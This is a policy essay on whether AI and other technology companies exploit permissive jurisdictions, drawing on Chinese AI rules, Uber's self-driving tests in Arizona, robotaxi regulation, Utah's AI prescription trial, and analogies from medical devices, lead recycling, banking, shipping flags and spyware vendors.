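Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national regulations. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers should test a model on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. No American federal law required anything similar for chatbots.

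But the Chinese rules do not make every kind of AI safe. Many of the checks concern political content, and the 2023 regulations do not cover systems that an organization builds for itself and does not offer to the public, such as a police force's internal software. Chinese regulators also softened the regulations before issuing them. The first draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, but under the final version they only have to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. The final version also gives development and security equal weight, which suggests that Beijing feels some of the same pressure as Washington.

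Chinese officials say that safety and speed go together. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organization Concordia AI, argued in TIME that August that China takes AI safety seriously and that the United States should too. He noted that Chinese regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. Other Chinese commentators, including Global Times, are more suspicious of American motives. Officials who speak at international meetings have a reason to present their country as careful, so China's regulations and their enforcement are better evidence of its approach than the speeches.

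The two-government example only partly fits this rivalry. American AI companies are very unlikely to move to China, where Google and Meta gave up their main services because of censorship, so the threat of relocation alone would give neither government much reason to loosen its rules. The pressure to loosen them comes from the fear of falling behind in military and economic power. A market-access rule cannot remove that fear, because a country can gain military power from AI that it never sells abroad.

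The argument is also much stronger for some rules than for others. A rule that delayed every new American model by a year could plausibly help China catch up, but Colorado's requirement that lenders look for discrimination would not, because those lenders do not compete with China's military. Officials rarely make this distinction when they cite China as a reason to oppose state laws in general. For most sensitive uses outside the military, a country could test AI thoroughly without slowing the development of its most advanced models.

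China's willingness to wait probably depends on what it is asked to do and whether it can check that the United States is doing the same. The 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden on human control of nuclear weapons did not require either side to give up an advantage it wanted. An agreement to slow the development of advanced AI would require both sides to give something up, and each would want a way to verify that the other was complying.

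### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI matters for national security but questions whether deregulation improves that security. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that deregulation does so, and argues that this belief rests on three mistaken assumptions.

Loosening safety rules to move faster may not produce a lasting lead, because AI is software and spreads quickly. Abiri notes that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. A country that permanently gives up a safety rule may gain an advantage that lasts less than a year.

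Another argument for loosening rules is that they slow innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies, because uncertainty about who will be liable can make them hesitate. Much of the evidence comes from environmental law, where one research review found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness.

Abiri also disputes that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He expects more disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term and easier access to biological weapons later. In the long term, he fears that countries will deploy AI they cannot control. An enemy can exploit a weakly protected American model, so a country that removes safeguards may strengthen its rivals.

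In terms of the two-government example, Abiri thinks the 6 units that a lax government hopes to gain are mostly imaginary. If so, each country would be better off with strict rules whatever the others did, and none would need a treaty before protecting itself. Abiri argues that countries fail to protect themselves because companies prefer to avoid accountability and politicians prefer simple stories.

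The best reply relies on Abiri's own point that AI spreads quickly. If Chinese models are only months behind, strict American rules would delay a dangerous capability only briefly. They would also slow American developers, so the United States might face the same threat from a foreign model and have less advanced AI to defend against it.

A short lead can also be valuable. A country whose AI finds software flaws three months before anyone else's does can use that time to fix its hospitals' and power companies' systems. A three-month review would use up the whole lead. The evidence from environmental law is of little use here, because a three-month delay matters little to a carmaker that spends five years developing a model.

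This reply is a good argument against slow reviews of AI that defends against attacks, and for letting defenders use such systems early. It is a much weaker argument against testing the software that a hospital, a court or an employer uses. If a hospital in Ohio waits for the results of a trial, the delay will not expose American patients to harm from a foreign model. The hospital's patients might lose something from the wait, but regulators can weigh that loss against the danger of an untested product without considering China.

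## How developers use permissive jurisdictions

A permissive jurisdiction is a country, state or zone whose rules or enforcement for an activity are weaker than those of its peers. AI developers can use one in four ways:

1. They test or deploy a product there.
2. They choose a lenient home regulator or test scheme and sell elsewhere.
3. They serve users in a strict country from computers in a lax one.
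4. They accept a government's invitation to test under relaxed rules.

These practices endanger different people. Testing cars in a lax state puts that state's residents at risk, and they can vote against the officials who let the company in. A company that serves users in another country endangers people who live under strict rules that don't reach the company. A government that invites a company in can set conditions first, such as a limit on the number of patients.

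### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016, Uber began running self-driving Volvos in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles told it to get a testing permit, which 20 other companies already had (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*). Uber refused, arguing that the permit requirement covered only cars that could drive without a person watching, and that its cars needed constant monitoring (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*).

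After a week, California's DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. The next day, Uber put the cars on trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly invited the company, saying, "California may not want you, but we do."

The permit rule Uber avoided was not very demanding. The California DMV said it could issue a permit in less than 72 hours, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). Permit holders also had to report crashes and how often their systems handed control back to a person, so Uber may have minded the disclosure more than the delay. Fortune (2016) noted that Uber already had projects in Arizona, so it may have planned to go there anyway. Uber obtained the California permit in March 2017.

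### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

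- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The system detected the woman. It classified her as a vehicle, then as other things, including a bicyclist, and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path.
- **1.2 seconds before impact:** The system recognized an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold off hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the human operator take over.
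- **0.2 seconds before impact:** The delay ended, but the system still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to do so when braking could no longer prevent a crash.

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving to avoid possible radar interference.

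That left the operator as the last safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

Uber had made such inattention more likely and harder to catch. Two employees rode in each test car until the fall of 2017, when Uber cut this to one after a new tablet simplified the second person's job. The change let Uber run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom checked the footage. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

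The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. Uber had never submitted an application or safety statement to that department, because Arizona asked for neither. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but twenty months later other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

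### Would California have prevented it?

The Uber case is strong evidence that a company can move a dangerous activity to a laxer state almost immediately and that a governor may compete to attract it, but much weaker evidence that the move caused the death. Uber removed the second operator about nine months after it left San Francisco, and by then it held a California permit. California required an operator in the car, but the conditions the NTSB listed did not include a second one. Uber also tested in Pittsburgh, where its self-driving division was headquartered, and Pennsylvania had no state guidance on such tests at the time.

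California's officials might have questioned companies more closely than Arizona's, who asked no questions. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators and have experts review it before issuing a permit. But it noted that no comprehensive study had measured which state rules work. Critics of California's reporting rule, for example, argued that it could tempt companies to leave a struggling system in control to have fewer handovers to report.

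Pennsylvania's later guidance addressed Uber's failure more directly. Under it, a company that applies to test above 25 miles per hour needs either a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a lone operator. Pennsylvania introduced this rule, the one most likely to have helped, only after the fatal crash in Tempe, which state officials told the NTSB had significantly influenced the guidance.

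The role of competition between companies is also uncertain. Uber's wish to run more test cars suggests it was in a hurry, but a company without a close rival may also want more data.

Few companies seem to have followed Uber out of California. By January 2019, the state had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator, about three times the number of companies that held one when Uber left.

### Driverless taxis under different state rules

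American states still regulate driverless taxis very differently. The table compares California's rules, from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), with Texas's, from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Before commercial service without a driver | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, 50,000 without one, and a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe | A written statement by the company that the vehicle meets six requirements, such as being able to obey traffic laws |
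| Grounds for restricting a company | Public safety | An unsafe vehicle that has caused serious injury or is likely to |
| How the state can act | It can limit a fleet's size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather | It can restrict or revoke permission, after giving the company time to fix the problem |

The mileage requirement is a weak reason to leave California. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover the required miles for each phase in ten days. Preparing the safety argument probably takes much longer, and officials might reject it.

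Texas has kept some safeguards for driverless cars. Companies need insurance, a device that records data, and a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the car. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, traffic citations go to the company that holds the state's permission to operate.

Texas also became stricter in 2026, which does not fit a simple race to the bottom. Companies have needed state permission since May 28, and the public can now file safety complaints, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The change followed incidents in which robotaxis blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

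In March 2026, a car from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, tried to enter a Houston carpool lane in the wrong direction. Another drove into floodwater in April, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Texas legislators had passed that law in 2025, before either incident. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles over a car that entered a flooded Texas road, so a failure in a permissive state led to a much wider repair.

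Nevada approves each company separately. In August 2026, it allowed paid driverless rides in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. It capped Tesla's fleet at 5,000 vehicles for the first year, and Waymo's and Aviari's at 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). A cap limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt before somebody notices it, though it does not make any single car safer.

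Lenient states cannot exempt a carmaker from federal standards. In September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal. The next day, federal regulators began investigating whether the car complied with safety rules, Fortune (2026) reported. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check those certifications.

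Tesla had a strong commercial reason to declare that the Cybercab complied with the rules, because a company that seeks an exemption instead can build only a limited number of cars. Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no human controls, is limited to 2,500 a year, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). If regulators accept Tesla's reading of the rules, Zoox, which also tried to certify its own vehicle in 2022, will be at a large disadvantage. By mid-November, Cybercabs were running in some US cities and Tesla was selling them to selected customers, according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026).

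A strict state can also affect what a company does elsewhere. In November 2026, California called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from its freeways after they had driven into construction zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. The company described the restriction as temporary, according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

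California's order had no legal force in other states. But if Waymo's cars run similar software everywhere, they could make the same mistake in Texas, and the company would struggle to defend a fatal crash there after ignoring California's warning. The pause shows how one state's strict rule can spread when the safety problem is in the product.

### Driverless taxis in the Gulf

In late 2025, the Chinese company WeRide began carrying paying passengers in Abu Dhabi without a safety operator in the car. The United Arab Emirates no longer required one but still required a permit.

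WeRide's move to the Gulf is a poor example of a company fleeing strict rules. Some Chinese cities already allowed driverless taxis, and the US government had barred Chinese automated driving software from new cars starting with model year 2027. WeRide therefore had good reasons to go to the Gulf even if safety rules there were as strict as China's. Unless Abu Dhabi publishes detailed crash reports, few outsiders will be able to tell whether passengers there face more danger than those in San Francisco.

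### Choosing a regulator or test scheme

The EU's AI Act creates a different opportunity for arbitrage by requiring member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Some governments hope to attract AI businesses by starting early. Ahern (2025) warns in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that if national schemes interpret the Act differently, companies may choose the most favorable one, a practice she calls "sandbox arbitrage". For example, a company that makes software for screening job applicants could go to whichever country requires the least proof that the software treats applicants fairly.

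So far this is a warning about incentives, and companies could gain only a limited amount. European sandboxes cannot relax the Act's requirements, and completing one does not give a company a legal presumption that its product complies. Ahern worries that companies may therefore not use the sandboxes at all.

Companies can also change their legal home without moving their work. Tesla and SpaceX moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas, according to Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*. Incorporation mainly determines which state's law governs disputes between a company's managers and shareholders. A carmaker that reincorporates in Texas still needs California's permission to run driverless taxis in Los Angeles, so the move has little bearing on safety.

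### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the startup Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. State law normally leaves each renewal to a licensed professional, but under an agreement with the state's AI office, the system can question the patient and send the renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval.

The trial still has several safeguards. It excludes painkillers, attention deficit drugs and injections. The system refers uncertain cases to doctors, who also review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Doctronic had to insure the system against malpractice claims.

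Before the trial, Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases, or all but four. That is encouraging, but renewing a prescription is a different task from urgent care. A patient with a sore throat describes a new problem, while one who has taken a blood pressure drug for years may not know that it has begun to damage their kidneys.

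The review of 250 renewals can also miss rare errors. If doctors found no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence limit. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. Utah could learn more by having doctors keep checking a random sample of renewals after the first 250 and by tracking whether patients later need hospital care.

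Waiting for a doctor has risks too, because patients who run out of a drug may miss doses. A fair test would compare the system's errors with doctors' mistakes and the harm from late renewals. The trial is a much better way to make this comparison than an unrestricted launch, because Utah chose relatively low-risk drugs and can end the agreement.

### Ukraine's offer to weapons makers

In July 2025, Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defense technology group, invited foreign companies to test weapons at the front. Under its "Test in Ukraine" program, companies send their products and train soldiers online. Ukrainian forces then use the weapons and report back. Brave1 said it especially wanted air defenses, drones that intercept other drones, and AI-guided systems.

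The program offers conditions that companies cannot legally or practically create at home, such as enemy jamming and live targets. The laws of war still apply. Ukraine belongs to a treaty that requires governments to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and its commanders remain responsible for how their troops use it. Companies may also need an export license from their own government.

Ukraine has a stronger reason to accept immature technology than a country at peace. A drone interceptor that works half the time could save lives if the alternative is no interceptor, and its failures are easy to see. An AI system that picks targets is more dangerous to test in combat, because soldiers may never learn of its mistakes. If soldiers' reports go only to the army and the manufacturer, outsiders will also struggle to count any civilian harm from foreign companies' tests.

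Another army that bought a weapon on the strength of its record in Ukraine would still need to test it for its own conditions.

### How mobile AI companies are

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with fewer rules, but gives no example of a company that has done so. How easily a company can move depends on what it sells and where its customers are.

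A driverless taxi has to operate where its passengers are, and a sepsis detector has to work with a particular hospital's records, so market-access rules apply to both wherever the company is based. Moving may not let a company escape liability either, because courts can often hear a case brought by someone injured in their territory even if the company is based elsewhere. Large developers would also find it hard to move because they need reliable electricity, specialized staff and data centers full of scarce chips, none of which they can quickly replace.

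Chatbots are more mobile, since a company can serve users in one country from a data center in another. The user's government can still fine a company that has offices or customers in its country, or order internet providers to block the chatbot, but a developer with no money or staff there has less to fear.

Once a developer in a permissive country publishes a downloadable model, people in stricter countries can run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot take it back. Their governments can still regulate a hospital or police force that uses the model, but private misuse is much harder to detect.

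Inference Magazine argues that AI will make companies more mobile. If AI agents do much of the work that people now do, companies can move that work between data centers instead of persuading employees to relocate. Companies would then give more weight to computing power, electricity prices and regulation when choosing where to operate. This is plausible for software and research planning, but the magazine acknowledges that laboratories and their equipment would still be hard to move.

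Threats to leave a jurisdiction are a poor guide to what companies will do. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI did briefly withdraw ChatGPT from Italy that spring over a privacy dispute, and Meta and Apple have also delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe. In these cases, Europeans lost access to products for a time, but the companies did not move hazardous activities to a laxer country and sell the results back to Europe.

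Uber, by contrast, did move the hazardous activity when it left. The move was easy because Uber had only 16 cars in San Francisco, which had been there for a week, and it needed test roads more than it needed Californian customers. Testing a product before it has customers is therefore probably easier to relocate than selling it afterward.

### The "offshore AI" forecast

*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) predicted that AI companies would exploit differences between countries' laws much as money launderers do. In one imagined scheme, a company wants to use misinformation to sway a neighboring country's election, which its own country forbids. It uses a holding company in Bermuda, an algorithm licensed from Ireland and a data center in Brazil, then sends the profits to Guernsey. Each country's investigators would see only part of the operation.

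The comparison with money laundering is good in some ways because data crosses borders quickly, ownership can be hard to trace, and small countries can profit from looser rules. Nussbaum also expected models to become smaller and cheaper to run, so that organizations with less reputation to lose than OpenAI or Google could run them.

But this was a forecast, supported by analogies rather than cases of offshore AI. It also fits some uses much better than others. A propaganda business can hide its servers and owners because its audience never needs to know who runs it. A company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals can't hide as easily, because it has to sign contracts, connect to their records and answer when something goes wrong.

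The best evidence for the forecast would be a case in which a developer moved abroad because of a safety rule, kept serving people in the country it left, and caused harm that the rule would have prevented. The lack of a well-known example is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a successful scheme would be hard to detect.

### When a permissive place helps people learn

Regulators are partly guessing when they write rules for a new technology, and results from a place with looser rules can show whether stricter ones are necessary. If patients in Utah who have their prescriptions renewed by AI do as well as patients who have them renewed by a doctor, other states will have less reason to require a doctor. The idea for regulatory sandboxes came from clinical trials, which also expose a limited number of people to a product before anyone knows whether it works.

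Clinical trials produce useful knowledge because researchers decide in advance what to measure, compare the results with those of another group and stop if patients are harmed. Arizona did none of this with Uber and did not even ask for a safety plan, so it could learn little from thousands of uneventful trips. Utah's agreement is closer to a trial, but its value depends on whether the state measures and publishes outcomes.

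There is little research on whether sandboxes work. Ahern cites evidence that financial technology companies attract more investment after a country introduces one. This may be because investors prefer less legal uncertainty, and the evidence does not measure whether customers are safer.

When bystanders cannot opt out, a government also has more reason to demand evidence from simulations and closed tracks before public tests, and to keep the early tests small and slow. A patient in Utah can avoid the AI by asking a doctor for a renewal, but people crossing the road in Tempe had no say in whether Uber tested its cars there. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in each car.

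## Whether lax jurisdictions led to unsafe deployment in other technologies

Governments have regulated AI for only a few years, so there is little evidence of how developers respond when one country is stricter than another. Other technologies have a longer record. Each case raises the questions of whether activity moved because of the rules and whether more harm followed, and the answers can differ. For example, California's permit rule sent Uber's test cars to Arizona, where one killed a pedestrian in Tempe, but that death might have happened under California's rules too.

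### Medical devices

Companies can usually sell a new high-risk medical device in Europe before they can sell it in the United States. Grennan and Town (2020) studied this gap in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, using coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. In the European Union, private organizations called notified bodies certified that a stent was safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large randomized trial. Many stent makers were American but typically launched in Europe first.

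Between 2004 and 2013, European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier. The gap varies widely by device. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports a median gap of one month for devices that went through the FDA's lighter route for products similar to existing ones, and 36 months for those that needed a full new review. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found lags of three to seven years among 27 heart devices, only seven of which had US approval.

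The rules therefore did affect where companies went first, but Europe had not necessarily relaxed its rules to attract them. Grennan and Town attribute the difference in rules to political history, so a jurisdiction can be permissive without having joined a race to the bottom.

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) provides the best-known evidence on harm. It followed 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that won European approval between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 27 percent of the devices that Europe had approved first had been subject to a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 percent of those that the United States had approved first. After adjustment for device type, approval route and company size, the rate for the Europe-first group was an estimated 2.9 times the other group's. The estimate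 is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.2.

The main weakness of this comparison is that companies chose where to apply. The 232 devices in the Europe-first group include 103 that the United States had never approved. Some of their makers may have judged that the device would fail an American review. In that case, part of the difference comes from weaker devices going to Europe rather than from Europe's failure to test devices of equal quality. That is still a drawback of a lenient market, but American-style trials would then have kept more of those devices off the market than they improved.

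Safety alerts are also an imperfect measure of harm, because they do not count injured patients and a more vigilant regulator may issue more of them. European records were especially poor. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, describes researchers who asked manufacturers for details about 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain and received them for four. If European authorities missed or hid many problems, the true gap between the two groups may be larger than Hwang and colleagues found.

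Private certification may have added to the secrecy. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which a notified body said it worked on behalf of the manufacturer and treated the clinical data as commercially sensitive.

Earlier access also helps patients, so more recalls do not prove that Europe's rules were worse overall. Grennan and Town weighed the two effects for stents. Researchers had published a trial for 20 percent of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85 percent of those the FDA had approved. The trials averaged 280 patients for the first group and 1,313 for the second. Using a model of how hospitals chose stents, Grennan and Town estimated that the combined benefit to patients and makers in Europe would have been greatest, 3 to 7 percent higher, if European trials had lasted at least 16 or 17 months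 longer. They found no statistically significant difference between the American requirement and the best one. Their estimates cover extra evidence of effectiveness, because both regions already required evidence of safety.

European doctors learned almost nothing about a stent's quality from using it, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's later outcome. They learned from the trials that companies ran to enter the American market. Hwang told TCTMD that European clinicians seemed to be waiting for those results before recommending a device. Their caution therefore made up for some of the regulator's leniency.

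Europe therefore also relied on stricter American testing. Grennan and Town estimate that European patients and makers would have been 6.4 percent worse off if the United States had tested as little as Europe did. When an official points to a lenient country where nothing has gone wrong, that country may have benefited from trials done elsewhere.

### Lead battery recycling

In January 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter. Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. The new US limit mainly affected plants that melt down used vehicle batteries to recover the lead. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) examines the effects of the change in both countries.

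Airborne lead near the affected American sites fell by about 44 percent, but some of the battery recycling moved to Mexico. American exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 until January 2009, then quadrupled by the end of 2014. The value that Mexican recycling plants added to their materials grew by 243 percent between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62 percent in the previous five years. Similar Mexican industries shrank slightly in the later period, so a general boom does not explain the growth.

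To measure harm, the researchers compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. After 2009, the share of babies with low birthweight (under 2.5 kilograms) rose by 2 percentage points in the nearer group relative to the farther one, from a starting level of 9.5 percent. The increase came from hospitals run by the health ministry, which mainly serve poorer families and where the relative rise was 4.8 points. The researchers found no clear effect in private hospitals or other public ones.

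These results are better evidence on both questions than the findings on medical devices, because the American limit changed on a known date and the mothers had no part in choosing it. But nobody systematically measured airborne lead outside Mexico City, so the researchers had to infer the increase in pollution from the growth in recycling. They also had Mexican production figures for only every fifth year. Tanaka and colleagues note that their data do not include plants operating without authorization.

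The study also does not establish that total harm rose, because the researchers did not measure how much the cleaner air improved the health of people living near the American plants. But the American rule clearly harmed some Mexican families, who had no vote on it. In the earlier example of two governments, each waiver harmed patients in both countries, whereas here the United States shifted harm to Mexico by tightening a rule that Mexico did not match.

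Reviews of the wider research on "pollution havens" find some evidence that stricter rules reduce a country's exports of dirty goods and the investment it attracts, but little direct evidence that dirty production moves from rich countries to poor ones. One explanation is that the industries with the highest clean-up costs are often hard to move.

Battery recycling is unusual in combining high clean-up costs with materials that are easy to transport. Engineers estimated that meeting the new limit would cost 14 American plants $9.6 million a year, or less than $700,000 each on average. Old plants probably faced much higher costs than that. Mexico already had recycling plants, so an American company could send batteries across the border without building a plant there.

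### Banks that lend abroad

A bank can take risks abroad without moving its headquarters. By 2008, foreign banks, most of them from western Europe, controlled around 80 percent of bank assets in central and eastern Europe, according to the European Central Bank's *Research Bulletin* (2012). Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat’s away the mice will play*, used this foreign ownership to test whether strict rules at home make banks less careful abroad. They examined lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries.

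The researchers compared towns within the same country so that differences in national rules or growth would not distort the results. In the Estonian town of Lihula, for example, only Sweden's Swedbank had branches, so they matched every firm there with Swedish regulation. They treated a firm as risky if no outside auditor had checked its accounts.

Banks from countries that restricted activities such as insurance and securities trading had lower lending standards abroad. In a 2011 draft, Ongena and colleagues estimated that a risky firm was about 7 percent less likely to be denied credit if its local banks came from countries with fairly tight restrictions rather than fairly loose ones. The effects were stronger when supervisors at home were less efficient.

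But strict rules did not always push risk abroad. Banks from countries that made it hard for new competitors to enter lent more cautiously elsewhere, possibly because comfortable profits at home gave them less reason to take risks. Rose similarly found that profitable airlines had fewer accidents.

The study's biggest weakness is that the researchers could not see which bank had accepted or refused a firm. They assumed that firms dealt with banks in their own town, which is reasonable for small businesses but makes the comparison less precise. They also did not measure whether the loans were repaid. The study counts an honest bakery with no auditor as risky, even though lending to it may benefit the town.

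Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, found strong evidence that banks transferred funds to markets with fewer regulations, and they warned of a possible race to the bottom. The effect depends on the kind of rule, however. When euro-area countries tightened limits on particular kinds of loan, their banks shifted lending to other countries, but when they raised capital requirements, which apply to the lender itself, the banks lent less abroad. A company finds it harder to escape a rule that covers all of its business than one that covers a single activity in one place.

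### Shipping and flags of convenience

A merchant ship is subject to the law of the country where its owner registers it, known as the flag state. Some countries run open registries, which accept ships whose owners have no other connection to the country. Critics call these registries flags of convenience. American owners began moving ships to Panama's registry in the 1920s, partly to serve alcohol on passenger ships during Prohibition and partly to avoid American wages and labor rules. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity, although few of the owners live there.

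Rules clearly influence where owners register their ships, but taxes and crew costs do too, so a change of flag is not proof that an owner wants to skimp on safety. Changing flags also costs less than almost any other kind of relocation, because the ship can keep the same route, engine and cargo, and only the paperwork changes.

In March 1978, the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz lost its steering, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil on the French coast. The wreck made many Europeans unwilling to rely on distant flag states, but one accident is weak evidence about Liberia's fleet as a whole.

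Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, European countries and Canada rank ship registries by how often their inspectors detain each registry's ships. Open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners, vary widely in this ranking. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the white list of good performers, alongside Denmark and Norway. Panama slipped to the grey list in 2023, and Comoros and Cameroon have been on the black list. A country can therefore open its registry to foreign owners and still hold their ships to decent standards. However, the ranking measures detentions rather than accidents, and inspectors look hardest at ships they already suspect.

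Fourteen European countries signed the Paris agreement on port inspections in 1982, which changed shipowners' incentives. Their inspectors board foreign ships in port, check them against international safety conventions and can hold a ship until its owner repairs it. An owner can register a ship in a country with lenient rules, but that country can't exempt the ship from inspection when it unloads in Rotterdam. The inspectors also share their results, so an owner gains little by sending an unsafe ship to Antwerp instead.

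Since 2011, ships with good records and well-rated flags have faced fewer inspections. Delays in port are expensive, so owners have a reason to choose a better flag, and registries have a reason to remove their worst ships. Registries still compete for business, but they now compete partly on their safety records.

Inspectors detained ships in roughly 9 percent of inspections at the start of the 2000s and about 3 percent by the late 2010s. Inspections don't explain all of that improvement, because owners scrapped many old ships over the same period and new international rules phased out single-hull oil tankers. In 2008, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff estimated the effect of inspections more directly, using Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. They found that ships had 63 percent fewer faults at their next inspection. This figure may overstate the effect, because a ship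 inspected in an unusually bad state will often look better next time anyway.

The shadow fleet, the tankers that carry sanctioned oil, is a test of what happens when ships no longer need those ports. In December 2022, the G7 countries barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil sold above a set price. Traders responded by assembling hundreds of mostly old tankers. Many are owned through shell companies that hide the real owner, carry insurance that may not pay out, and change flags every few months. Some fly the flag of a country that has never registered them.

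These tankers can load in Russia and unload in Asia without stopping at a port in the European Union. Asian ports also have inspection agreements, but a government that wants the oil has less reason to detain the ship. European coast guards monitor the tankers, but the law of the sea limits their power to stop passing ships.

In December 2024, Finland seized the Eagle S, a Cook Islands-flagged tanker, because police suspected it of damaging an undersea power cable with its anchor. Inspectors then found 32 faults on the ship. A year and a half earlier, the Pablo, a 26-year-old Gabonese-flagged tanker, had exploded off Malaysia, and three of its crew went missing. Two cases are too few to establish an accident rate, and nobody has a reliable one for a fleet whose ships change names and flags so often.

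The owners moved these ships away to evade oil sanctions, not safety rules, and lax safety accompanied the secrecy. But the fleet shows that port inspections work only on ships whose owners need to use the port.

### Spyware vendors

Commercial spyware lets a government secretly read the messages on someone's phone and turn on its microphone. Vendors say they sell it for fighting crime and terrorism. Most of these sales need an export license, so a vendor that chooses its home country also chooses which officials review its customers.

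Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, had companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. Its founder, Tal Dilian, is a former Israeli intelligence officer, but locating companies in these countries put much of the group's business outside the reach of Israel's export officials. Dilian had earlier worked from Cyprus, and left after police there investigated a van full of surveillance equipment he had shown to a journalist.

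The European Union has a common law on exporting spyware, but each member state issues its own licenses. Sophie in 't Veld, who led a European Parliament inquiry into spyware, said in 2022 that vendors took advantage of this. By her account, they used Cyprus and Bulgaria as export hubs, Luxembourg for banking and Ireland for its favorable taxes. Greece has acknowledged licensing the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar. This is quite close to Nussbaum's forecast of offshore AI, with a different country for each part of the business.

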